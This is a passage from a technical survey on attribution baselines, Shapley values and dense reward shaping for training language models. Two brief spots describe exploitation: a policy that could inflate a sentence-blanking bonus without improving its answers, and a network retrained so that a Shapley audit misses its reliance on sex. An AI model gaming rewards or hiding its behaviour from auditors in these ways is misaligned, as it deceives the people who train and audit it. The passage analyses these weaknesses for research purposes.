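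For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses a baseline in which every word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model, is set to zero. No actual text has this representation. The paper justifies the choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so a zero embedding represents a word with no importance. With this baseline, the paper found that a model for classifying questions relied on "how many" to predict a numerical answer, as it should, but also treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

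A neutral baseline can also be one where the model is undecided. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, place the baseline on the decision boundary, where a classifier's output favors no class. If the output is the probability of "elephant" against "no elephant", the boundary is at 0.5, while an output near zero means the model is confident there is no elephant. The choice of baseline therefore determines whether attributions explain a change from indecision or from a confident "no elephant". Morasso and colleagues propose an algorithm that searches for boundary points and picks one for each input, but they tested it only on synthetic data.

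*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) explains that a black baseline image gives no attribution to black pixels, because their distance from the baseline is zero. This happens even when the pixels belong to the object, as with the black parts of a killer whale. Any single-colour baseline likewise gives no attribution to pixels of its own colour. In the paper's medical example, the baseline is all zeros, so a patient's blood sugar of 0 would get no credit for the model's warning, even though that level would be fatal.

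Each replacement they considered has its own drawback. The image furthest in colour from the input removes the blind spot, but it contains so much information about the input that it no longer represents missing information. A blurred copy favours fine detail, because smooth areas look much the same after blurring. Random noise can match a pixel by chance. Averaging over many baselines reduces that problem, but it requires choosing a distribution to draw them from, and training images are only one option.

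Sturmfels and colleagues compared the baselines on 1,000 images by removing the pixels that each one ranked highest and measuring how far the classifier's score fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that such a test favours baselines that represent missing pixels in the same way. They did not name a best baseline.

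They also did not trust judgements by eye. They trained a network on handwritten digits with a patch in one corner whose brightness identified the digit, and the network learned to rely heavily on the patch. A simple edge detector, which did not use the network at all, produced the more convincing picture of what made each digit recognisable.

More recent measurements show how large the baseline's effect can be. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three attribution methods on 500 images with three baselines each. The score below compares how the classifier's confidence responds when pixels are added in order of attributed importance and when they are removed in the same order. Higher scores are better.

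| Method | Black image | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.1564 | 0.2720 | 0.3036 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.2540 | 0.3320 | 0.2884 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.3453 | 0.3247 | 0.3138 |

The second and third methods replace the straight line with another path. The guided version moves the features with the smallest gradients first, and Kim and colleagues' spectral version adds broad structure before fine detail. Changing only the baseline nearly doubled the score of ordinary integrated gradients. With a black image as the baseline, the spectral method scored more than twice as high as the ordinary one. With a blurred copy the gap was about 3%, and with the average colour the guided method scored highest. A comparison on a single baseline could have supported quite different conclusions, depending on the baseline.

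Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, compared two special tokens as baselines in BERT-type models. PAD is filler that brings texts to the same length, and MASK marks the hidden words that these models learn to guess in training. A baseline of 100 MASK tokens gave an output of 0.07, while 100 PAD tokens gave 1.12. With 10 tokens, the outputs were 0.48 for MASK and 0.97 for PAD, and with a single token they were 1.36 and 1.40. MASK therefore meets the near-zero condition for longer texts, but neither token meets it for very short ones. Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest that training may have changed PAD's embedding, whereas MASK has to stand for any word equally.

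Left-to-right language models, such as the GPT family, have no MASK token, so Sinha Roy and Kundu use PAD or the zero embedding instead.

The path from the baseline to the input is also a problem for text. The point halfway between a zero embedding and the embedding of "good" may not correspond to any word, in which case the gradient there describes how the model responds to an input it never receives. Sinha Roy and Kundu replace the points on the line with nearby words. On one set of film reviews, hiding the 20% of words that their method ranked highest lowered a model's prediction by 0.389, compared with 0.248 for ordinary integrated gradients. Their method changes both the path and the baseline, so the larger drop can't be attributed to the MASK baseline alone.

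### Shapley values and the missing definition

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, in which players earn a joint payoff and need a fair way to divide it. Let the players join one at a time, and give each the amount by which the payoff rises on joining. That amount depends on who is already there, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

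Here n is the number of players, v(S) is the payoff that a group S earns by itself, and the sum runs over all groups without player i.

This formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms. The shares add up to the total payoff (efficiency). Two players who always contribute the same amount get the same share (symmetry). A player who never contributes anything gets nothing (dummy). If two games are added together, each player's shares add too (linearity).

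To apply the formula to a model, one treats the features as players and v(S) as the output when only the features in S are present. But a model that expects ten features can't run on four. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that researchers have filled this gap in several ways, three of which are these:

- A single baseline takes every absent feature from one fixed input.
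- A random baseline takes the absent features from an input drawn from some distribution, without regard to the features that are present, and averages the output over many draws.
- A conditional expectation averages the output over inputs that agree with the actual one on all the features present.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) has a small example in which they give different results. For a version with text, suppose a program gives an answer 1 point if it contains the right number and 0 if not, regardless of whether it includes a unit. In the available data, half the answers have both the right number and a unit, and the other half have neither. We want to explain the score of an answer that has both.

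| Absent features come from | v(neither) | v(number) | v(unit) | v(both) | Share of number | Share of unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer with neither | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A random answer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Answers that match on what is present | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The unit gets half of the credit in the last row, even though the program never reads it. Anyone who knows only that an answer has a unit can infer that the number is right, so v(unit) is 1. The unit gets 0.5 when it comes first in the order and 0 when it comes second, which averages to 0.25.

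Every row satisfies all four axioms, because the axioms determine how to divide v and the rows differ only in which v they use. The dummy axiom gives zero credit to a player that adds nothing to v, which is not the same as a feature that the model ignores. The proof that the Shapley value is unique applies to a given v, so it is no reason to prefer one row to another.

Shapley values and integrated gradients can differ even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives the first number all the credit, because it is the smaller one at every point on the straight line between the baseline and the input. The Shapley value gives each number half the credit, because the minimum stays at 0 until both numbers have changed from their baseline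 values. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective.

### Should replacements follow the data or the model?

The random and conditional versions agree only if the features are independent. When they aren't, the random version pairs values that never occur together. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with three inputs, the third of which is the product of the other two. Width, height and area would be an example. If width and height are present and the area comes from another example, the model might receive a rectangle of 2 by 3 with an area of 50. Its training data contained nothing like this, so its output may be almost arbitrary, but that output is still used to calculate the Shapley value.

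Such an input is out of distribution. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a classifier that tends to classify any image with many random black pixels as a dog. If black pixels represent absent pixels, the explanation of a real dog picture may depend heavily on this tendency.

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue from such cases that replacements should follow the data. They tested this on 10,000 synthetic points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five features followed the opposite value, and a detector learned to identify these points with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation should rank those five features highest. With random replacements, a quarter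 of the explanations failed to do so at minimal noise, and two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional replacements had a far lower error rate. Random replacements did badly because they broke the agreement between features and so created new outliers.

In a second experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further to hide its dependence on sex. The altered network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data, but the random version now gave sex an attribution of zero, so an auditor who relied on it would have cleared the network. The conditional version gave similar explanations for both networks.

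Janzing and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that the inputs of a program cause its output, so one can set any input to any value, whatever its relation to other features in the world. Setting some inputs by hand and letting the others vary as they normally do gives exactly the random version, with baselines drawn from the data. On this view, the 0.25 for the unit in the table is a mistake, because adding or removing a unit would never change the score.

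This argument applies to SHAP, a widely used package for Shapley values. Its designers defined it with conditional expectations and used random replacements as an approximation because they were easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation correct and the definition wrong, and they warn other researchers against "improving" the package by making it closer to its definition.

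Conditional expectations are also hard to estimate. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if each of an input's values is unique in the data, knowing any one feature identifies the whole input. Whichever feature comes first in the order gets all the credit, so all features get equal shares on average, whatever the model computes. In their study of 442 diabetes patients, a linear model used only three of ten features, but the conditional version also gave credit to the other seven. Looking up matching texts in a collection would run into the same problem, since most passages of more than a few words appear only once. Frye and colleagues train a generative model to supply the replacements, so the explanation also depends on that model's quality.

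Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. They also show that conditional values depend on how one lists the features. Suppose a model outputs 1 if A and B are both present and 0 otherwise, and each is present half the time, independently of the other. For an input with both, A and B get 0.375 each. Now add a feature C that always equals B, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. A's share rises to about 0.417, while B and C get about 0.167 each, or 0.333 together. Similarly, when a text makes the same point in two sentences, someone has to decide whether to count them as one player or two.

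Kumar and colleagues doubt that Shapley values suit what people want from an explanation, and advise against them outside narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, are more optimistic because they treat the baseline as part of the question. In their example, 90% of applicants to a moving company are men, and a model recommends all of the men and none of the women. When the baselines are random applicants, a recommended man's sex gets an attribution of only 0.10, which makes the model look nearly fair.

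Merrick and Taly show that such a value is an average over separate comparisons. The man's sex gets an attribution of 1 against each woman and 0 against each other man, so 0.10 is the share of women among the applicants. Someone who wants to know why the company chose this man over a woman should use only women as the reference, which gives an attribution of 1. Sundararajan and Najmi similarly suggest that, for a rejected loan applicant, the baseline should have the same age as the applicant, so that the explanation covers only things the applicant can change.

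The conditional version doesn't break down into comparisons with a fixed set of references, because the inputs it averages over change with the group of features present. Merrick and Taly's solution therefore favours Janzing and colleagues' side, though it doesn't solve the problem of strange inputs. The two sides also seem to answer different questions. Frye and colleagues offer an explanation that catches proxies, which an auditor needs to find out whether a model uses information about sex. An engineer who wants to know which input to change needs the interventions that Janzing and colleagues describe.

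*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) tries to keep both kinds of information by using knowledge of which features influence which. It splits each feature's total effect on the output into a direct part and a part that passes through other features. Attribution methods also disagree in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It concludes that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that researchers should report the baseline with the result.

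### Replacing words with plausible words

For text, a language model can supply the conditional replacements. Take the review "The plot is dull", to which a classifier gives a 0.05 chance of being positive. To measure what "dull" contributes, hide it and let a BERT-type model propose words for the gap. Suppose it proposes "good" with probability 0.5, "thin" with 0.3 and "dull" with 0.2, and that the classifier gives the resulting sentences 0.95, 0.20 and 0.05. The average is

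0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.545

so "dull" gets 0.05 − 0.545 = −0.495. Every sentence the classifier reads is ordinary English, which avoids the worst problems of blank tokens and zero embeddings.

This method undervalues predictable words. In a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge, nearly every word proposed after "San" will be "Francisco". The average output then nearly equals the original, so "Francisco" gets almost no credit even if it is the only word the classifier uses. Routine calculations scored near zero under resampling for the same reason.

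Deleting or masking the word would reveal that dependence, but the output could also change because the model reacted to an unfamiliar string. The PAD results suggest that this second effect can be large, since the output for strings of pure filler ranged from 0.69 to 1.40 depending only on their length.

One remedy is to retrain the model on inputs with missing features, so that such inputs are no longer outside its training distribution. Kim and colleagues used a test of this kind on small images to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of unfamiliar inputs. But retraining produces a different model, and Sturmfels and colleagues describe how this can mislead. Suppose two features carry the same information and the original model uses only the first. An attribution method that credits the first feature is right about that model. If we delete that feature and retrain,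 however, the new model uses the second and loses no accuracy, so the correct attribution looks wrong.

### From explaining a model to training one

Part of this dispute does not apply to generated text, because its causal order is known and each piece depends on the ones before it. Kumar and colleagues describe a variant of the Shapley value that averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Text written from left to right has only one such order. If v is the continuation value of the text so far, each piece's share is its advantage.

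This version uses conditional replacements, but it doesn't require estimating their distribution from data, because the policy is that distribution and can be sampled directly. The reward model or verifier also scores only complete texts of the kind the policy generates.

The argument over interventions still matters when a trainer inspects the reward model itself. If good answers usually contain polite phrases, a conditional explanation may credit the politeness even when it has no effect on the reward model's score. Changing only those phrases is a better test of what affects the score.

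The plausible-word method carries over less well to training. A BERT-type model fills a gap using the words on both sides, so its proposals depend on what the policy wrote after the gap. Subtracting a baseline that depends on later words can bias the update. This is not a problem when explaining finished text, because nothing is updated.

Completeness also matters less in training than in explanation. An explanation that divides a reward of 1 among ten sentences is easier to interpret if the shares add up to 1. A policy-gradient update doesn't need the shares to add up, because a reference that depends only on the prefix changes the sum of the credits but not the expected update.

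But a flawed baseline does more damage in training. In the census experiment, Frye and colleagues had to alter the network to exploit the weakness of random replacements. Reinforcement learning searches for such weaknesses by itself. Suppose a trainer adds a bonus for each sentence equal to the fall in score when that sentence is blanked. A policy can then increase its bonus without improving the answer by stating an essential fact in only one sentence, because blanking that sentence then lowers the score more.

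Finally, training on credit changes the policy and so may change the baseline for that credit, whereas an explanation leaves the model unchanged. Suppose training raises the probability of step A from 0.6 to 0.9 and lowers B to 0.08 and C to 0.02, while the chance of success after each step stays the same. The policy's average success rate rises from 0.76 to about 0.87. Step B's credit against the expected continuation therefore falls from −0.06 to about −0.17, even though B leads to a correct answer as often as before.

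## Comparing with an empty or blanked text

An empty reference takes little compute because the policy does not have to generate any new text. A scoring model either processes the finished response again with a piece missing or makes a single backward pass through it. Several training methods work this way, but some replace the missing piece with blank spaces, padding, or a vector of zeros, while others delete it.

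### Blanks and Shapley values

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a reward model's score among the parts of a response, which are tokens, phrases or sentences, depending on how long the responses are. To score a subset of parts, SCAR keeps their words in the original order, fills the other positions with empty spaces, and runs the reward model on the result. It sets the score of the empty text to zero. The policy receives each part's Shapley value as a reward when it finishes writing that part.

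An exact calculation needs 2^N scores for N parts, which is about a thousand for ten sentences and a million for twenty. Cao and colleagues reduce this to roughly N² with Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value that adds or removes whole groups of neighbouring parts together. Even so, 1,000 training steps on a summarisation task took 48 GPU-hours with tokens as the parts, compared with 7 for phrases. The reward was about the same, though each was run only once.

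Cao and colleagues write that the missing parts should ideally come from the policy, with the subset's value being the average reward over such samples. They call the blanks a practical approximation. (The ideal would be hard to reach, since a left-to-right model fills a gap without seeing the later parts that are supposed to stay.)

An example from the SCAR paper shows how much the two references can differ. The prompt is "While some scenes were", and the policy continues with "initially disturbing to sit through" before it praises the film. SCAR gives "disturbing to sit through" negative credit, "powerful" +2.2 and "moving" +4.0. But after "While some scenes were", almost any natural continuation is a criticism, so the phrase may be no worse than the average of what the policy would otherwise have written there. Blanking the phrase instead compares it with making no criticism at all, which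 is very unlikely after this prompt.

The experiments cover three tasks. GPT-2 small completes film reviews and earns reward for positive ones, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model summarises Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model answers users' requests. All runs use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm that also trains a value function. The table gives the average reward on test prompts over five runs.

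| Task | Whole score at the last token | Score split evenly over tokens | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

The even split is a useful control because it gives the policy frequent rewards without indicating which words contributed to the score. On film reviews, it accounts for 0.87 of the 2.41-point gain. It adds almost nothing on summaries and makes results worse on instructions, so SCAR's benefit on those two tasks must come from where it places the credit. SCAR also scored higher on all three tasks than attention-based credit, which splits the score according to the reward model's attention weights.

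These rewards come from the same model used to train the policy, and its scale is arbitrary. Language-model judges provided a more independent comparison on about 1,000 responses per task. They preferred SCAR's summaries to those from ordinary training 61.2% of the time and to those from attention-based credit 60.3% of the time. For instructions, the figures were 56.3% and 54.9%. SCAR also did better by this measure, but the improvement was much smaller than the increase in reward from 1.60 to 4.35 might suggest.

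Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, use the same idea but fill the gap with a mask token. In their worked example, a reward model scores "I like apples" at 2.1 and scores versions with one or more words masked lower. The Shapley values are about 0.32 for "I", 0.62 for "like" and 1.17 for "apples". They also try LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the scores of many masked copies. A search procedure then tunes how much weight each kind of credit gets in the reward.

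Their results for the empty reference alone are weak. On a set of helpfulness prompts, training with Shapley credits reached a reward of 5.91, against 5.94 for ordinary training. The win rate over the starting model rose from 48.7% to 53.95%, but on a second dataset it fell from 57.64% to 53.81%. A tuned mixture of Shapley and LIME credits did best, with a reward of 6.58 on the helpfulness prompts and higher win rates on both datasets. Adding attention weights as a third source lowered the reward to 5.74. A successful search for weights would have given an unhelpful source no weight, and Koo and colleagues suspect that their 25 trials were too few.

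### Padding out the reasoning

Khandoga and colleagues use the result of their padding test, the fall in the answer's probability, as a weight instead of a reward. The weight ranges from 0.5 for the least important span in a response to 4 for the most important, and it multiplies the response's ordinary group-based advantage. Training therefore makes a span more likely if the answer was right and less likely if it was wrong, and the padding test determines only how strongly. A span that was essential to a wrong answer gets a large penalty.

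They trained three small models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with three runs for each condition. They used two controls to test whether the weights carry information. One assigns weights at random, and the other inverts them so that the least important spans get the most weight.

| Model | Counterfactual weights | Equal weights | Random weights | Inverted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
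| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.3% | 83.4% | 82.5% | 81.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7% | 85.6% | 85.8% | 85.3% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 78.9% | 78.2% | 78.1% | 76.4% |

The gains over equal weights are 0.8 to 1.1 points. At the end of training, only the gain for Qwen2.5-3B was statistically significant (p = 0.002). Averaged over all of training, the gains for both Qwen models were significant, one of them barely (p = 0.035 and 0.049), and the gain for Llama was not. The results with inverted weights are stronger evidence than these small gains, because inverted weights did worse than equal weights on every model, by up to 1.8 points. The weighted runs also reached the final accuracy of the equal-weight runs after 100 to 225 of the 500 steps, although each step took 32% to 74% longer.

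The measured importance mostly looks sensible. Chains of equations appeared in 28.3% of the most important spans and 2.5% of the least important ones. But in one solution, about how many of 36 buffet dishes a man can eat, the least important of nine spans was the calculation that produces the answer, "36 − 10 + 2 = 28". Khandoga and colleagues explain that this calculation is mechanical once the earlier numbers are known. Another reason may be that the next line repeats the 28, so the answer remains in the text when padding covers the calculation.

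Replacing a span with padding made the answer more likely for 481 of the 13,737 spans (3.5%). Khandoga and colleagues call these spans distractors, and many were headings or restatements of the problem. Distractors made up a smaller share of the spans in wrong solutions (3.2%) than in right ones (4.9%). Khandoga and colleagues note that 76.1% of distractors came from wrong solutions and suggest that verbose reasoning is associated with failure, but wrong solutions supplied about 83% of all spans. In a wrong solution, padding a distractor makes the wrong answer more likely, so the distractor may have been good reasoning.

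Longer spans tended to score as more important, with a correlation of 0.56 between length and importance. Padding a longer span removes more information but also makes the text more unusual, and the test cannot separate the two effects. Khandoga and colleagues acknowledge that models never see padding in the middle of a text during pretraining. They suggest drawing replacements from the model instead, which takes more compute.

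The method brought no gain on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. Its best checkpoint solved 53.7% of them, compared with 54.2% with equal weights. Khandoga and colleagues give two possible reasons. Their program for finding spans looks for arithmetic, and whether code is correct depends on many parts at once.

In theory, the weight can also bias the average update because it depends on which span the policy wrote, much as the factor 1/(1 − p) did for comparisons that exclude the chosen step.

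### Gradients towards a null token

Covering one span at a time is too slow for scoring every token separately. Two methods from 2026 estimate all the credits from a single backward pass. If eᵢ is the embedding of token i and e₀ is the embedding of a "null" token that stands for missing content, the estimated credit is

Cᵢ ≈ ∇R · (eᵢ − e₀)

where ∇R is the gradient of the score with respect to eᵢ. The formula takes the slope of the score at the actual text and extends it in a straight line to the null token. Using one slope is much cheaper than averaging along the whole route, as integrated gradients does, but it again gives zero credit wherever the score has levelled off.

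*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. It uses the credits to set how much extra reward or penalty each token of a step receives. The null token is the scoring model's padding token, which rarely appears inside a response and so carries little meaning there, but is still a real token whose embedding the model has processed.

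They tested this choice by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four different null tokens. The table gives the average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, with two simpler reward schemes for comparison.

| Reward | Null token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer, step scores and token credit | Padding token | 53.8% |
| Final answer, step scores and token credit | Average of all embeddings | 52.5% |
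| Final answer, step scores and token credit | Zero embedding | 51.4% |
| Final answer, step scores and token credit | End-of-turn token | 50.3% |
| Final answer and step scores | None | 50.6% |
| Final answer only | None | 48.0% |

With the best null token, token credit adds 3.2 points to the result from step scores alone. A zero embedding adds only 0.8, and the end-of-turn token slightly lowers the result, so the choice of null token can remove the entire benefit of the method. Wu and colleagues explain that the end-of-turn token marks a finished response, which is closely tied to what the model judges, so inserting it adds a signal instead of removing one. The zero embedding and the average are vectors the model has never received as input. The comparison covers one policy and one scoring model, and the figures have no error ranges, so the order of the middle two is uncertain. Still, no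 other method in this section comes with a test of which replacement to use.

The method beat training on final answers alone for every model and benchmark that Wu and colleagues tried. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, average accuracy rose from 26.4% to 35.8%. Access to a process reward model accounts for 2.6 points of the 5.8-point gain in the table. Replacing that reward model with the weaker of two alternatives lowered the result from 53.8% to 50.0%.

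Surprisingly, the method works better when it uses only the size of the credit and discards the sign. A token that lowered the score of a good step then receives a larger reward than a token that had no effect. A version that kept the sign scored 52.6%. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because positive and negative credits are out of balance within a step. A single slope may also give the wrong sign too often.

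*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers open-ended tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. The judge is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. Given a response and one criterion, it outputs true or false. When the output is true, the method takes the gradient of that output's log probability and multiplies it by each token's embedding, which is the formula above with e₀ = 0. It then converts the results into positive shares that add up to 1 and uses them to divide the criterion's reward among the tokens. Even a token that made the output less likely gets a small positive share.

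Zhang and colleagues note that other baselines are possible, but say they chose zero "for simplicity" and did not test another. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, the zero embedding lost most of the benefit, though they used a different scorer and different tasks.

Grad2Reward nevertheless outperformed GRPO with whole-response rewards for all three policies on all four tasks. On HealthBench, a set of health questions with scoring criteria, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 44.5 with Grad2Reward and 39.5 with whole-response rewards. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 51.1 and 47.8, respectively.

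The paper also compares the formula with two variants that use only the size of the gradient and so need no baseline. It reports that both beat GRPO on every task, but the row labelled GRPO in that comparison repeats the scores of the untrained model. Both variants do worse than the GRPO scores in the main results on two of the four tasks. Gradient size alone is therefore a poor guide to credit, and the comparison with a zero embedding, though crude, adds useful information.

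### Scoring the text as it grows

*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) credits each token with the change in the reward model's score when that token is added to the response so far. Neither score includes the later text, so removing the token leaves no gap to fill. Because a reward model processes a response from left to right, one pass supplies all the scores.

The differences add up to the full response's score minus the bare prompt's score. Li and colleagues do not assume that the bare prompt scores zero, and subtracting its score does not change the ranking of responses.

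On a question-answering dataset, this raised the reward that PPO reached from 1.455 to 3.475 for LLaMA-7B, from 3.965 to 5.625 for LLaMA3-8B and from 4.155 to 4.504 for Qwen2.5-7B. With GPT-4 as judge, only LLaMA-7B clearly improved. Its wins over the starting model rose from 33.5% to 59.5%, and its losses fell. For LLaMA3 and Qwen2.5, both wins and losses increased because there were fewer ties. The lead of wins over losses went from 12.5 to 13.0 points for LLaMA3 and from 6.5 to 5.0 for Qwen2.5.

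In a test with separate models for helpfulness and harm, most versions of RED improved both scores or improved one while slightly lowering the other. The exception used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response with the average of the others. Its helpfulness score rose from 1.326 to 2.270, but its share of safe responses fell from 44.2% to 37.0%.

Li and colleagues also added random noise to the token rewards and subtracted the same amount at the end of the response, which kept the total unchanged. Training still beat the ordinary method when the noise was as large as the natural spread of the rewards. They say this supports the claim that an imperfect division of the reward can still work. But the noise was unrelated to what the policy wrote, so it averages out over many responses. The test does not cover a division whose errors depend on the policy's choices.

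### Shares that depend on later text

The methods differ not only in what they put in the gap but also in how the credits enter the update.

| Method | In the gap | Scored by | Does a token also get credit for later rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Empty spaces | Reward model | Yes |
| Koo and colleagues | Mask token | Reward model | Yes |
| Khandoga and colleagues | Padding | The policy's probability for its answer | No, the credit is a weight |
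| Wu and colleagues | Padding token's embedding | Process reward model | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Zero embedding | Frozen copy of the policy | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Nothing, since the text stops there | Reward model | Yes |

Cao and colleagues prove that SCAR leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They argue that the Shapley values of a response add up to its original score, so every response, and therefore every policy, earns the same total as before. This argument is correct, but they also describe SCAR as potential-based shaping, which requires each bonus to be the difference between the potentials of two successive prefixes. They don't specify a potential in the proof, and in general none exists, because the first sentence's share is unknown until the policy has written the rest.

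Koo and colleagues do name a potential, which is the sum of the shares of all tokens so far. A potential has to depend on the prefix alone, but those shares come from the complete text, so the same prefix can have different potentials in different responses.

This matters because PPO credits each step only with the rewards that arrive at that step or later. Ignoring earlier rewards is normally safe, because the prefix fixes them and anything that depends only on the prefix cancels out of the expected update. It isn't safe with Shapley shares, because a later sentence can change an earlier sentence's share.

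Suppose the policy has written a first sentence that scores 0 on its own and now chooses between two second sentences. Sentence X completes the first sentence, and together they score 1, but X alone would score 0. Sentence Y scores 0.6 with or without the first sentence.

| Second sentence | Total reward | Share of first sentence | Share of second sentence | Prefix difference for second sentence |
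|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

X is the better choice by 0.4, but when the policy chooses the second sentence, only that sentence's share is still to come, which is 0.5 for X and 0.6 for Y. If the policy picks each with probability one half, the expected push on X's logit should be 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = +0.10. Counting only the Shapley rewards from the second sentence onward gives 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.025, so training makes the better sentence less likely. The difference of 0.125 is X's effect on the first sentence's share, which the update for X leaves out.

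SCAR can mix the two kinds of reward by giving a fraction α of the score as Shapley shares and the rest at the end. X then has a remaining reward of 1 − 0.5α and Y has 0.6, so the rival, Y, wins whenever α is above 0.8. Cao and colleagues set α to 1.0 for summaries and to 0.8 for film reviews and instructions. A value of 0.8 would produce a tie in this example.

Prefix differences do not have this problem. The first sentence's reward is fixed before the policy chooses the second, so X receives 1 and Y receives 0.6. An error in the reward model's score for the first sentence alone would not change the gap between X and Y. If that score were wrongly 0.3, X would receive 0.7 and Y 0.3, which is still a gap of 0.4.

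How often such reversals happen in practice is unknown. SCAR raised the reward on all three tasks, so reversals cannot have dominated there. They occur only when the value of one part depends on another. If each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount, later text does not change earlier shares and the error disappears. The positive words in a film review may come close to this, but the steps of a proof do not. None of SCAR's tasks focuses on multi-step reasoning. The same method of dividing credit can also give credit to a sentence that repeats an earlier one, because the repeat takes part of the earlier sentence's share.

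Grad2Reward has a similar weakness. Its judge reads the whole response before the method divides the reward, and each token gets credit for all the shares from its position onward. If two endings satisfy a criterion equally well, but one receives 70% of the shares and the other 30%, the first gets more credit even though the total reward is the same.

Using a single average as the reference for every position also adds noise. Suppose every response gets a reward of 1, and all tokens have equal shares of it. The reward still to come falls from 1 at the first token to almost 0 at the last, with an average of about 0.5. Early tokens therefore get positive credit and late tokens get negative credit, although no response was better than any other. These credits roughly cancel over many samples, but ordinary GRPO would have made no update.

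### Scores for unfinished and damaged texts

Reward models learn from complete responses, so their scores for blanked or cut-off texts may mean little. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, makes this objection to earlier methods that scored partial responses. Zhang, who also co-wrote SCAR, presents it as the solution because it assigns credit within a complete response. But SCAR computes those credits by scoring many versions of the response with blanks in them. A sentence with blanks probably resembles a reward model's training data less than one that stops early. SCAR's experiments do not include RED, so they do not show whether blanks or early stops make the scores less reliable.

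Scoring errors also affect the two methods differently. When a reward model scores a prefix wrongly, RED moves some reward from before that point to after it, or the reverse. The shift is the same for every later choice, so the error only adds noise. When a reward model scores a blanked text wrongly, the error changes shares in a way that depends on the whole response, and it may favour one choice over another.

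SCAR's zero for the empty text causes a separate problem. Adding a constant such as 5 to all of a reward model's scores makes no difference in the model's training, but it changes the shares SCAR assigns. The score of every subset with at least one part rises by 5 while the empty text stays at 0, so whichever part is added first gets the whole 5. Each part comes first equally often across the possible orders, so in a response of N sentences each share rises by 5/N.

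The total rises by 5 for every response, but this constant can still favour responses of a particular length. Suppose a policy has just written its first sentence. If it writes one more, 5 × 1/2 = 2.5 of the constant is still to come, and if it writes nine more, 5 × 9/10 = 4.5 is. The arbitrary constant alone makes the longer response look better by 2 points, and a constant of −5 would favour the shorter one. The film reviews had to be between 16 and 24 tokens long, which left little room for this effect, but the instruction task allowed 8 to 256. Subtracting the score of the bare prompt from every score, as RED in effect does, would remove the constant.

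Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier checking only the final answer cannot meaningfully score a fragment. One can still calculate Shapley values, but the line with the correct answer gets the whole reward and the reasoning gets nothing, because a subset scores 1 if it includes that line and 0 otherwise. Since each earlier step also receives credit for later rewards, this is the same as ordinary training with one reward at the end.

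Tests for code tend to have the opposite problem. If a ten-line program fails its tests whenever any line is missing, each line gets a credit of 0.1, whether it contains the key idea or just closes a loop.

Khandoga and colleagues avoid using the verifier by measuring the policy's confidence in its own answer, and Wu and colleagues do so by using a process reward model. Both methods therefore credit text for its influence on a model's estimate, which may be wrong. Scoring an unfinished solution by whether it leads to a correct answer requires finishing it first.

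## Comparing with a typical response

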